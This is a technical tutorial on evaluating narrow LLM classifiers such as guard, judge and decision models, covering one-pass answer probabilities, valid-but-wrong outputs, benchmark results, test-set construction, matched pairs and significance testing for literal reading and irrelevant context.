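# Testing narrow LLM classifiers: literal reading, conflicting criteria and irrelevant context

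## What narrow classifiers are and why a valid answer can be wrong

A narrow classifier is a language model used only to judge a text by returning a yes or no, a label from a list, or a score. Programs use these models when they don't need prose. For example, code that sorts support tickets needs only the name of a queue and perhaps a number to compare with a threshold.

*Guard models* check content against a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, reads a message and outputs one label from a fixed taxonomy. *Judge models* grade another model's output against a criterion. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 can read a maths problem, the reference answer and another model's solution, and reply "correct" or "incorrect". *Decision models* take a text and questions that the caller defines, and return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The best-known decision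 model is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026.

In practice, these categories overlap. A general chat model becomes a judge when prompted to grade or a guard when prompted to filter, and TypeSafe publishes a recipe for using Jev as a guard. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) could therefore run Jev, five prompted chat models and Llama Guard 3 on the same phishing emails in *Same Attack, Different Judge*. The techniques are also older than the products. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces the decision-model interface to earlier work in which language models chose among a few label words, to decoders that permit only outputs of a given form, and to search rerankers that score a document by the probability of "yes".

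### States, questions and options

The *state* is the text or record that the question is about. Jev accepts the state as a plain string, a structured record or a list of chat messages, and answers three types of question about it.

In a Choice question, the classifier picks one of 2 to 255 options. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket in which a customer reports that the app crashes on startup and asks for help the same day. The question is whether the billing, technical or delivery team should handle the ticket. Jev outputs "technical", with probabilities of 0.03 for billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery.

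TypeSafe uses the name Noul, short for Bernoulli, for yes/no questions (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). A Noul returns a single number, the probability of yes, and the calling code sets the threshold that turns it into a decision.

A Score question has 2 to 10 ordered levels, each described in words, and returns the average level weighted by probability. Suppose the levels of urgency are 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The score is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.70 × 3 = 2.6. The average can mislead because a score of 2 may come from a model that assigns all the probability to "medium" or from one that splits it evenly between "low" and "high". Those are very different situations for a support desk. Jev also returns the probability of each level, so the caller loses this difference only by storing the average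 alone.

### The one-pass answer

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the network once for each token. A *one-pass answer* comes from a single run, without any written intermediate steps.

Call the state $s$, the question $q$ and the set of allowed answers $O$. The model returns a probability $p(o \mid s, q, O)$ for every option $o$ in $O$, and the probabilities sum to 1. The answer is the most probable option:

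$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o \in O} \; p(o \mid s, q, O)$$

The probability of that option is the *confidence*. In the ticket example, the answer is "technical" and the confidence is 0.95. If the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question is 0.42, the answer at a threshold of 0.5 is "no" and the confidence is 0.58.

TypeSafe uses the word confidence for a different number. For a Choice question with $n$ options whose largest probability is $p_{\max}$, Li and colleagues give the formula as

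$$\frac{n \cdot p_{\max} - 1}{n - 1}$$

which is 0 when all options are equally likely and approaches 1 when one option takes everything. The ticket's 0.95 becomes 0.925 on this scale. A value of 0.5 can mean a probability of 0.75 with two options or 0.55 with ten, so a threshold that works for one question does not carry over to a question with a longer list. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, found that in their outputs this number was almost exactly a rescaling of the chosen option's probability (a correlation of 0.9997), and they ignored it.

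How Jev computes its probabilities is not public. *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) used 10,000 calls to the service to infer that Jev is a transformer that encodes the state once, handles each question in a separate branch and reads the probabilities directly from its internal representations. Hume calls this speculative, and nobody outside TypeSafe can confirm it.

With an ordinary open model there is no need to guess. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, describe a recipe that needs no training at all. They put the state and a numbered list of options in the prompt and ask for the number of one option. They then start the model's reply themselves, with the words "Best answer:" and an opening bracket, so that choosing option 2 amounts to continuing with "2" and a closing bracket. Instead of letting the model write, they look up how probable it finds each of these continuations.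 If $x$ is the prompt and $c_{k,1}, c_{k,2}, \ldots$ are the tokens of continuation $k$, the score of option $k$ and its final probability are

$$\ell_k = \sum_t \log p(c_{k,t} \mid x, c_{k,<t}), \qquad P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Even with more than 150 options, the network processes the prompt once and then runs one to three short further steps for all options in parallel.

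The division in the second formula makes the options' probabilities add up to 1, but it hides how much probability the options held in total. Suppose the network gives the ticket's continuation for billing a probability of 0.006, the one for technical 0.190 and the one for delivery 0.004. These add up to 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 is on continuations that match none of the options. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. A caller who sees only these three results cannot tell whether the options originally held 0.2 of the probability or all of it. Li and Wagle call the total on permitted continuations the "legal mass". It can collapse during fine-tuning, so they add a penalty to their training objective to prevent that.

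### Valid and wrong

An output is *valid* if it has the required format and is one of the allowed options, whether or not it is correct. Rescaling over a closed list is useful because it makes every answer valid. *JevVibe* (2026) describes a code-generation system that uses Jev to pick one of 50 classes of software weakness, partly because a chat model's reply sometimes cannot be matched to any of them.

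But the guarantee is only that the answer is in the list $O$, not that it is correct. In the crashing app example, the company's app might crash on startup when a licence has lapsed, and such tickets might belong to billing. The ticket does not mention licences, so the model gives "technical" a probability of 0.95 and "billing" 0.03. The code finds a permitted value above its threshold and sends the ticket to a technician who cannot solve it. No check on the output's form would catch this error.

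When none of the options fits, every valid answer is wrong. A request to close an account belongs to none of the three teams, but the model must still divide a total probability of 1 among billing, technical and delivery, and one will score highest. An "other" option helps only if the caller includes it and the model picks it.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured format and correctness separately. Each of 16 small judge models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, graded solutions that two other models had written for eight datasets of maths, science and general reasoning. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the solution. In the quick setting, it had ten tokens for a one-word verdict, which is about as close as a chat model gets to answering in one pass while still generating text. Every configuration produced 64,824 verdicts. A parser recorded how many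 replies contained a readable verdict, and a program checked the verdicts against the true result.

| Judge (ten-token setting) | Readable verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14B | 99.98% | 89.55% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99.98% | 86.79% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 100.00% | 79.76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.99% | 77.45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.00% | 73.92% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 94.02% | 43.15% |

A system that monitors format would flag only the last row. Qwen2.5-1.5B used the required format every time, but about one in four of its verdicts was wrong.

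The same judge can also be good in one domain and mediocre in another. The best models in the study, which follow the format more than 99.8% of the time, scored 92–97% on maths but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense about how everyday situations continue. However, a judge that replied "correct" to everything would be right about 89% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time. The gap between domains may therefore be partly due to how often the solutions were right.

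A cleaner comparison keeps the judge and dataset fixed. On WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.43% with ten tokens and 94.55% when it could reason at length first. Its overall rate of readable verdicts was 100.00% in both settings.

Decision models can also give valid answers that are wrong. In Li and colleagues' phishing test, Jev caught 62% of the phishing emails when nobody was trying to fool it, while three prompted GLM chat models caught 77–81%. All of Jev's answers were valid, including those for the 38% it missed.

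Confidence can help with this if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives at 0.9 are right. A caller can then set a threshold, accept the cases above it, and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person, which is called a *hand-off*. The share of cases above the threshold is the *coverage*. Calibration describes many answers taken together, so it can't identify which of them are wrong. Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that it also depends on the texts, so probabilities that fit one collection may not fit another.

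### From one product to a class of products

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026, charging $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. The company calls such models "System One models", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison, writing six days later, preferred Maggie Appleton's term "decision models" and pointed to open recreations of Jev. One of these, Kev, comes in three sizes and uses Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models. Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on the subject from 19 to 24 September, with at least fifteen open systems among them. Li and Wagle later counted over 60 community models on the leaderboard of JevBench, a public test for such models.

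New versions and competing products soon followed. By October, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) had compared Jev 1.13 and 1.14 with twelve reproductions. In November, *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) added two competitors, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. On that study's 1,440 tasks with unaltered inputs, both versions of Jev and the Microsoft model exceeded 93% accuracy, while Luna Decisions reached 79.0%.

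The format's main benefit to buyers is speed. Denney and DiGiuseppe timed Jev at 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, against 0.75 to 1.04 for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost chat model, but found Jev no cheaper than Luna at OpenAI's batch prices. Tang and Zheng conclude that the early papers do not show that typed output itself improves accuracy over reading label probabilities from a comparable language model.

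*LLM-as-Jev* provides the most direct evidence for that conclusion. With Li and Wagle's recipe and no training, Qwen3.5-4B answered 188 of the 231 public JevBench questions correctly (81.4%), the same score it reaches when it writes its answers out. Two community systems built on the same model scored 80.5% and 79.7%, the second after fine-tuning. These gaps are two and four questions, too small to rank the systems. The size of the underlying model matters far more. Qwen3-0.6B, read the same way, scored 56.7% overall and 33.3% on the hard questions, even though every answer was valid.

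Li and Wagle also let the 4B model reason within a fixed token budget before they read its answer, and its accuracy rose to 94.8%. So the model could correctly answer many of the cases it had missed in one pass when it was allowed to reason first. Anyone who reads a chat model's label probabilities is already running a decision model, even if the product isn't called one, and has the same reasons to test it.

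### Atomic questions

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of Jev's documentation, advises developers to ask for *atomic judgments*. An atomic judgment answers one specific, well-scoped question about one text. A highly knowledgeable person with the right context should be able to answer the question in a few seconds. If a question needs extended reasoning or weighs several factors, TypeSafe recommends splitting it into several questions and combining the answers in the developer's own code. In TypeSafe's example, a developer evaluating a startup pitch asks separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combines the scores in a weighted sum. If priorities change, the developer can adjust the weights without changing the questions.

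TypeSafe's guardrail recipe, which Li and colleagues reproduce, follows this pattern. It sends each message with four yes/no questions (jailbreak attempt, harmful request, medical advice, self-harm) and one Score question for severity. The code sends a message to review if any of the four probabilities reaches 0.35 and blocks it at 0.70, except that a self-harm case goes to a support path. A severity of 2 or more turns a review into a block.

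The advice is sensible because it leaves the weighing of factors in code that a person can read and test, but it has drawbacks that the documentation page does not discuss. If a decision needs three answers, each right 95% of the time and with independent errors, all three are right only about 86% of the time. Jev also evaluates every question in isolation, so two answers about the same ticket can contradict each other. And some questions do not split into factors at all. *Indirection* is the term for a question whose answer is stated nowhere and must be put together from two or more statements. For example, the customer's plan might be in the ticket, and the team that serves that plan might be on a separate line of the record. Asking about each line separately helps only if the developer knows in advance which lines to join.

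How finely to split a question is also unsettled. The advice could mean replacing a Choice among ten teams with ten yes/no questions. Li and Wagle report that a system scoring each option separately got 76.2% on JevBench, about five points less than their method, which shows the same model all the options together. But Tang and Zheng cite a population-simulation study in which asking one yes/no question per option gave much better calibrated probabilities than a single Choice.

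### The failures TypeSafe admits

TypeSafe's documentation for Jev 1.13 has a page titled "Model jaggedness". Li and colleagues, who consulted it on 12 October 2026, report that it lists nine known failure modes but gives no measurements of them. They describe only three, so the account below is partial and second-hand.

Jev answers a question exactly as written (item 1). We call this *literal reading* when the model goes by the words even though the asker or the writer of the text meant something else. For example, a support desk looking for customers who want a refund might ask "Does the customer mention a refund?" and get a yes for someone who writes that a refund is no use and the app had better start working. Li and colleagues suspect that literal reading helps explain Jev's false alarms in their moderation test, where it flagged 27% of benign requests, compared with 9–17% for the prompted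 chat models.

According to item 5, accuracy falls as irrelevant content accumulates in the state. A *distractor* is material that should not affect the answer, such as an email signature, a quoted earlier thread or the delivery terms at the foot of a ticket. Item 6 concerns adversarial content, which is text that someone put in the state to change the answer.

It is hard to act on a warning without knowing whether the failure affects one ticket in a thousand or one in five. Testers can measure this with *matched pairs*. The two test cases in a pair differ in only one respect, so the tester can trace a changed answer to that difference. For item 5, the pair could be the customer's original crash ticket and the same ticket with the delivery terms pasted underneath. The *flip rate* is the share of such pairs on which the answer changes although it should not. If the answer changes on 6 of 100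 pairs, from "technical" to "delivery", the flip rate is 6%.

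## Building the test set

Before collecting their own cases, users can look up how a model does on public ones. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) report the broadest results for Jev in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They ran version 1.13.0 on 37 public datasets and collected 346,009 responses for less than $10. For each dataset, they wrote one template that fixed the wording of the question and the options, tried it on 20 examples from outside the evaluation data, and then froze it.

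They also sent the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and read the option probabilities from a single pass, so neither model could reason first. Some of the accuracies:

| Dataset | Task | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 98.8% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | What does a pronoun refer to? | 91.4% | 76.3% | 61.6% |
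| CLINC150 | Which of 151 intents does a request have? | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| Banking77 | Which of 77 intents does a bank customer have? | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| ANLI | Does one text follow from another? (adversarial) | 73.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| AfriXNLI | The same, mostly in African languages | 64.0% | 63.6% | 51.5% |
| Emotion | Which of six emotions does a message express? | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |

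Jev did best when the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language was enough to determine the answer. It did badly on less widely spoken languages and on fine-grained or noisy labels, such as those in the Emotion dataset, which come from hashtags. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, its accuracy was 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. It was also poor at spotting void clauses in German consumer contracts. Its scores for the helpfulness of replies had a correlation of only 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.89 for its scores for the similarity of two sentences.

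Jev beat Qwen on 27 datasets, tied on one and lost on nine. The 95% intervals did not overlap for 11 of Jev's wins and none of Qwen's. Jev beat Gemma on all 37 datasets. However, the team wrote the templates for Jev, and both open models would probably have done better with reasoning on. Qwen was also level or slightly ahead at rubric scoring, with a higher correlation on 9 of 12 rating scales.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

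These results are most useful for ruling a model out, such as Jev 1.13 for sorting tickets in Nigerian Fulfulde. They are much weaker evidence that a model will work on a particular company's tickets, because accuracy can vary widely even when the question stays the same. In LLM-AggreFact, one of the 37 datasets, the model judges whether a document supports a claim, and the documents come from eleven sources. Jev's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was 90.6% on one source and 59.8% on another.

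The model may also have seen the benchmark in training. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Jev scored 94.3% in calculation-heavy subjects and 91.3% in the rest. This is odd because Jev answers without writing out any working, and TypeSafe lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Qwen and Gemma both did clearly worse in the calculation-heavy subjects than in the rest, and so did Jev on C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection.

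Deußer and colleagues therefore looked for signs of memorisation. When they moved every option to a different letter, Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. When they withheld the question and showed only the options, it fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. So Jev had not simply memorised letters or sets of options, but it could still have memorised questions with their answers. The team thinks exposure in training is the most plausible explanation. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a decisive test, which they leave to future work.

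Some tests are too easy to show differences between models. Tang and Zheng found several early papers that reported that Jev was as good as a larger model on tests where almost every model scored near 100%. In one case, each model scored 63 out of 63 on contract checks. On harder tests, Jev trailed strong models, for example by 5.8 points on contract inference and 14.6 on JudgeBench.

Accuracy on single questions also does not carry over to a series of them. Deußer and colleagues had Jev choose every action in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Jev completed 35% of the games, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and 45% of its steps repeated one of the previous two. Anyone who uses a narrow classifier in a loop therefore has to test the whole loop.

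### One score, several kinds of error

An overall score can also hide the errors that matter most to a user. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judge models on the work of research agents, which search for information and write reports. Each case pairs an original run with a copy in which an editing model has inserted one known error. The judge scores both versions and passes only if it scores the original higher. Ties count as failures, so a judge that scored at random would pass less than half the time.

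GPT-5.4 passed 50.8% of the cases involving errors in tool use, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 53.0%. The benchmark divides these errors into three types, and the models differ more on some types than they do overall. GPT-5.4 passed 90.9% of the cases with "structure" errors and Opus 81.8%. On "groundedness", which broadly means whether the evidence supports what the agent does with it, GPT-5.4 passed only 37.0% and Opus 51.9%. Opus therefore seems the better choice for someone who mainly wants to catch unsupported claims.

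The evidence supports only a tentative choice, though, because the percentages imply 54 groundedness cases and just 11 structure cases. GPT-5.4's 90.9% is 10 out of 11, with a 95% interval from about 59% to nearly 100%. A user who wants to know about a particular kind of error needs to choose it before collecting cases, and then collect enough cases of that kind.

### Writing the question and collecting cases

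The first step is to write the question and options exactly as the program will send them and read the answers to about 20 cases. This catches silly problems early. Deußer and colleagues labelled options with numbers at first, but switched to letters after the label "36" coincided with the answer to a question about which element has atomic number 36.

The next step is to write a rule for borderline cases. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a ticket from a customer whose payouts keep bouncing with an error code. In the request, billing covers "Payments, payouts, invoices and refunds" and technical covers "Bugs, outages and error messages in the product", so both fit. Jev chose billing with a probability of 0.97, but whether that is right depends on how the company divides the work. The rule might be that failed payouts always go to billing. It belongs in both the question and the labellers'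 instructions, since otherwise the test penalises the model for not following a rule it wasn't given.

The cases should be real and drawn at random from recent traffic, so that common tickets are common in the test. Rare but serious kinds, such as legal threats, need an extra sample with its own score. Building the set from tickets that an earlier model got wrong selects for bad labels as well as hard tickets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks made from pictures that models fail on, and found through human labelling that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard were wrong.

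Two people who know the work should then label every case independently, without seeing the model's answer. A labeller who sees "billing, 0.97" is likely to accept it. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrected two logic datasets, hid the tested models' outputs from its annotators for this reason.

The usual measure of agreement between labellers is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

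$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 92% of tickets and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.52 / 0.60, or about 0.87. The two annotators who checked the pairs for *Time to REFLECT* reached 0.86. A much lower value usually means the question is unclear, and it's better to rewrite the question before blaming any model.

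### Disputed labels

In test results, a wrong label looks the same as a model error. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, while studying which decisions need written reasoning. They had Qwen3.8-27B answer 831 public test items ten times each, with reasoning on, and set aside the 93 items on which it matched the official label in at most five runs. Of these, 65 came from Banking77, 25 from the medical dataset PubMedQA and 3 from the hard part of JevBench. Jev's answer differed from the label on 76 of the 93, and on 68 of those 76 it matched the answer Qwen gave in the majority of its runs.

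Removing the disputed items raises Jev's accuracy from 86.0% (116 errors on 831 items) to 94.6% (40 errors on 738 items). About two thirds of its apparent errors were on disputed items. More than a fifth of the 300 Banking77 items were disputed, so bad labels may also explain much of Jev's 20% error rate on that dataset in the table above.

When two models agree that a label is wrong, a person still has to check it, because both models may be making the same mistake. Tang and Zheng cite a study of rubric grading in which other language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on Jev's most confident errors. Removing every item that a strong model gets "wrong" will also inflate the score of any model that makes the same mistakes.

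When a model disagrees with a dataset's label, either one may be wrong. For *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), reviewers reread all 46 records on which o3-mini or GPT-4o disagreed with the labels. The annotators had been wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 supposed errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31, so most of the errors were real. The study also points out that nobody had reread the records where model and label agreed, though they could both be wrong. A fair review therefore includes a random sample of those records.

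For the support desk, a third person reads each disputed ticket and applies the written rule. If the rule doesn't cover the ticket, the people building the test set extend the rule and relabel similar tickets. They set aside disputed tickets that could reasonably go to either team. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that annotators were roughly nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items, but it identified ambiguity from the same annotations, which accounts for part of that link.

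Tickets that are set aside should be kept, because similar ones will keep arriving after launch and the model will classify them. The test report should state how many there are and give the accuracy with and without them.

### Matched pairs and the sealed portion

A set of ordinary tickets gives the overall error rate, but finding what causes the errors requires matched pairs, with a separate set for each failure mode. After one person makes the edited copies, a second confirms that the right answers haven't changed. The annotators for *Time to REFLECT* checked that the edited version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other serious problem.

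Even a careful edit can change two things at once. Pasting delivery terms under a ticket adds irrelevant content but also makes the ticket longer. A third version, with neutral text of the same length as the delivery terms, helps separate the effects of content and length. Yang and colleagues used this method when they replaced other users' entries in a log with essay text of the same length.

In some pairs, the two messages should have different right answers. For example, the customer might ask for a reply today in one message and say next week is fine in the other. Without such pairs, a model that answers "yes" to everything would have a flip rate of zero and look robust.

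Someone should also read the pairs that flip. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), automatic scoring found 63 apparent changes in chat models' behaviour, but a manual check confirmed only 17, and the rest were scoring mistakes. A decision model's answers don't need this scoring, but a careless edit that changes the right answer will still produce a false flip.

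Before anyone revises the questions, the team should split the cases into a working set and a held-out set. The team uses the working set to revise questions and set thresholds, and uses the held-out set only when everything is final. All versions of a ticket, and all tickets from the same conversation, go in the same set so that the team doesn't tune the questions on near copies of the test cases.

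At least seven of the 28 papers Tang and Zheng reviewed made design, metric or threshold choices after evaluation. In one of them, a series of input redesigns raised the correlation with human ratings of video quality from 0.576 to 0.797. Some of that gain may be real, but measuring how much would require data that wasn't used to choose the redesigns.

The sealed result applies to one version of the model. Deußer and colleagues expect that the name "jev-latest" will later point to newer versions, so production code should request the version that passed the test. Versions can differ a lot. Yang and colleagues report that after an update, the open model Kev-9B gave the same answer as before on only 82% of one group of their test items.

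### Reading the counts

Suppose the team has 400 matched pairs of tickets for the question "Does the customer need a reply today?" Each pair contains an original ticket and a copy with delivery terms added at the bottom.

| | Right with terms | Wrong with terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without terms** | 340 | 18 |
| **Wrong without terms** | 6 | 36 |

Accuracy falls from 358 out of 400 (89.5%) to 346 out of 400 (86.5%), a drop of 3 points. The answer changes on 18 + 6 = 24 pairs, so the flip rate is 6%. With a yes/no question, every flip changes whether the answer is right. With ten teams to choose from, the model can also switch from one wrong team to another, which raises the flip rate without changing accuracy.

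The drop could be luck. The exact McNemar test checks this using only the 24 pairs that changed, because the other 376 do not favour either version. If the delivery terms did no net harm, each changed pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is then

$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{6} \binom{24}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.023$$

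Luck alone would produce such a split about 2.3% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard, the terms do harm accuracy. The size of the harm is much less certain, since an approximate 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points.

A report needs both the flip rate and the test. If 12 pairs had flipped each way, the flip rate would still be 6%, but accuracy would not have changed and p would be 1. *Instability Floors* (2026) points out, for fairness audits of medical systems, that a flip count ignores direction and a test of direction misses effects that cancel out. Those effects still matter here, because a customer whose urgent ticket loses its priority is not helped when another ticket gains it.

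Some flips are noise, because Jev does not always give the same answer to the same request. Tang and Zheng cite one study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat, and another in which at most 1.33% of decisions did. At those rates, 400 pairs would show about three to five flips without any edit, well below the 24 in this example. Sending each original ticket twice measures the noise rate for one's own question.

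Testing several failure modes raises the risk of a false alarm. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) limits this risk with Holm's correction when it compares several methods of answering multiple-choice questions with a baseline method. Under this correction, the more tests there are, the lower the smallest p-value must be. With six failure modes, it must be below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008. If the smallest were 0.023, the team would have a reason to collect more pairs, but the result would not yet be statistically significant.

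### How many cases are enough

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs a test needs. For a yes/no question with flip rate $f$ and an accuracy drop of $d$, it comes to

$$N = \frac{7.85\,(f - d^2)}{d^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from the usual targets of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With $f = 0.06$ and $d = 0.03$, the team needs about 515 pairs. Their 400 happened to give a significant result, but if the true drop is 3 points, a fresh set of 400 would miss it roughly three times in ten. Detecting a drop of 1 point at the same flip rate takes about 4,700 pairs. Most teams cannot build that many, so they should decide in advance the smallest drop they need to detect.

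Large public benchmarks have the same problem. When Kotawala checked the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for the benchmark to resolve. Accounting for the similarity between questions from the same subject raised the count to six. Similarly, a team that writes ten versions of each of 40 tickets has 400 pairs, but far less information than 400 separate tickets would give.

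A perfect score also has a margin of error. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly drawn tickets. If its true error rate were $e$, the chance of this would be $(1-e)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about 1%. So the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 tickets a month, that could mean about 100 mistakes. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit, so ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tickets without a mistake.

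Calling the model ten times on each of the 300 tickets produces 3,000 answers, but it does not replace 3,000 tickets. The variance of the measured accuracy has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n\,m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tickets, $m$ the number of calls per ticket, $\sigma_b^2$ the variation between tickets and $\sigma_w^2$ the variation between calls on the same ticket. More calls shrink only the second term, which is already tiny for a model that changes about 1% of its answers. At 90% accuracy, 300 tickets give a standard error of about 1.7 points, and making ten calls for each ticket leaves it almost unchanged. Treating the answers as 3,000 independent cases would give 0.5 points, which is far too small. Repeats also can't reveal that the model always misreads tickets that mention two products if none of the 300 does. *Instability Floors* shows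 that the exact McNemar test is valid with a single call per version, so after one repeat to measure the noise, the money is better spent on new tickets.

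## Literal reading and wording

A wrong "yes" on a ticket can have several causes, and the output doesn't show which one applies. The question's wording may not match what the support desk wants to know. The customer may mean something that the message doesn't state. Or the model may be biased towards "yes" on questions of this form, whatever the ticket contains. Rewording the question helps if the wording caused the error. It often does little for a model that misses sarcasm, and it can hide a bias towards "yes" without removing it.

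### When the question misses the point

A support desk wants to phone customers back, so it has a model check each ticket with the question "Does the message contain a phone number?" A customer writes, "I've called 800-555-0199 four times today and nobody picks up." The model returns "yes", which is literally correct, but the number is the company's own hotline, and the code adds it to the call-back list. A better question is "Does the customer give a number where we can reach them?"

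A new colleague would probably guess the purpose of the first question, but Jev answers it as written, as TypeSafe admits. Strong chat models also misjudge the purpose of a question. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) inspected the explanations that GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ 32B wrote for their verdicts. Up to 98% were good. In the few others, the model had understood the task differently from the person who labelled the data. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that the prompt needs a clearer definition of the task, and don't call these explanations wrong.

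One way to find such gaps is to invent, for each question, a message that makes the literal answer "yes" when the intended answer is "no". If such a message is easy to think of, a customer will eventually send a similar one.

Option names are part of the wording too. Suppose a Choice question has an option called "urgent", defined as "the customer cannot use the product at all". A customer writes "URGENT!!! How do I change my profile picture?" and the model picks "urgent". If the option is called "product_unusable" instead, the message no longer matches its name. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sun and others which found that a positive or negative option name can change a decision model's choice even when the definitions stay the same.

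### When the text means more than it says

A model that reads a message literally can miss what the customer implies. Suppose an agent offers to send a replacement, and the customer replies, "By the time it gets here I'll have bought another one." If the question is "Does the customer turn down the replacement?", a literal model answers "no" because the reply contains no explicit refusal, and the company ships an unwanted replacement. A clearer question is "Does the customer turn down the replacement, either directly or by implying that they no longer want it?" A literal model can also mistake sarcasm for praise, as in "Brilliant update, now it crashes before I can even log in."

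The repair helps here only if the model can recognise the implication once the question asks for it. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on this for Jev. Ibrahim and Zaki ran Jev 1.13 and 19 chat models on 18 social science labelling tasks, with up to 500 texts per task. Several of the tasks depend on unstated meaning.

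Their measure is macro-F1. For a single label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the texts that deserve the label on which the model uses it. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages this score over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last column below comes from an earlier study that trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older model, on labelled examples of each task.

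| Task | Random | Jev | Best chat model | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 43.9 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 86.3 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Humour | 49.5 | 56.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 57.3 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 71.6 |

Jev trails the best chat model on all five tasks, by 4.5 to 15.8 points. That comparison is a little unfair, since the best of the 19 models varies by task and Ibrahim and Zaki picked it using the same texts. The results also don't show that Jev is especially weak on implied meaning. Its median deficit over the 15 tasks in the main comparison is 11.6 points, and its deficit on judging the political leaning of news articles (17.2 points) is larger than on any task in the table.

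The trained RoBERTa models beat every chat model on all five tasks. The gap is widest on empathy, where none of the 19 chat models reached the random baseline. A small model can learn the empathy labels from examples, so the labels must follow some pattern. The pattern plausibly reflects a rule in the annotators' instructions that the question doesn't convey. If so, the fix is to state the rule in the question or train a classifier on labelled examples, and a stronger model with the same question would not help much.

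On the empathy task, Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 for 78% of the texts, but only 38.3% of those answers were right. On figurative language, 97.5% of answers at that confidence level were right.

Chung and colleagues tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or feel. They gave 11,117 multiple-choice questions from nine public benchmarks to five decision models and seven chat models. Jev came first or second in all six groups of questions, including the one on non-literal and socially situated meaning. However, the chat models were cheap or old, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-3.5. Luna was also tested in Ibrahim and Zaki's study, where it scored higher than Jev on all five tasks in the table, though by only 0.2 points on figurative language and 6.3 on implicit hate. Across the two studies, Jev was roughly level with cheap chat models on implied meaning and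 behind the best ones.

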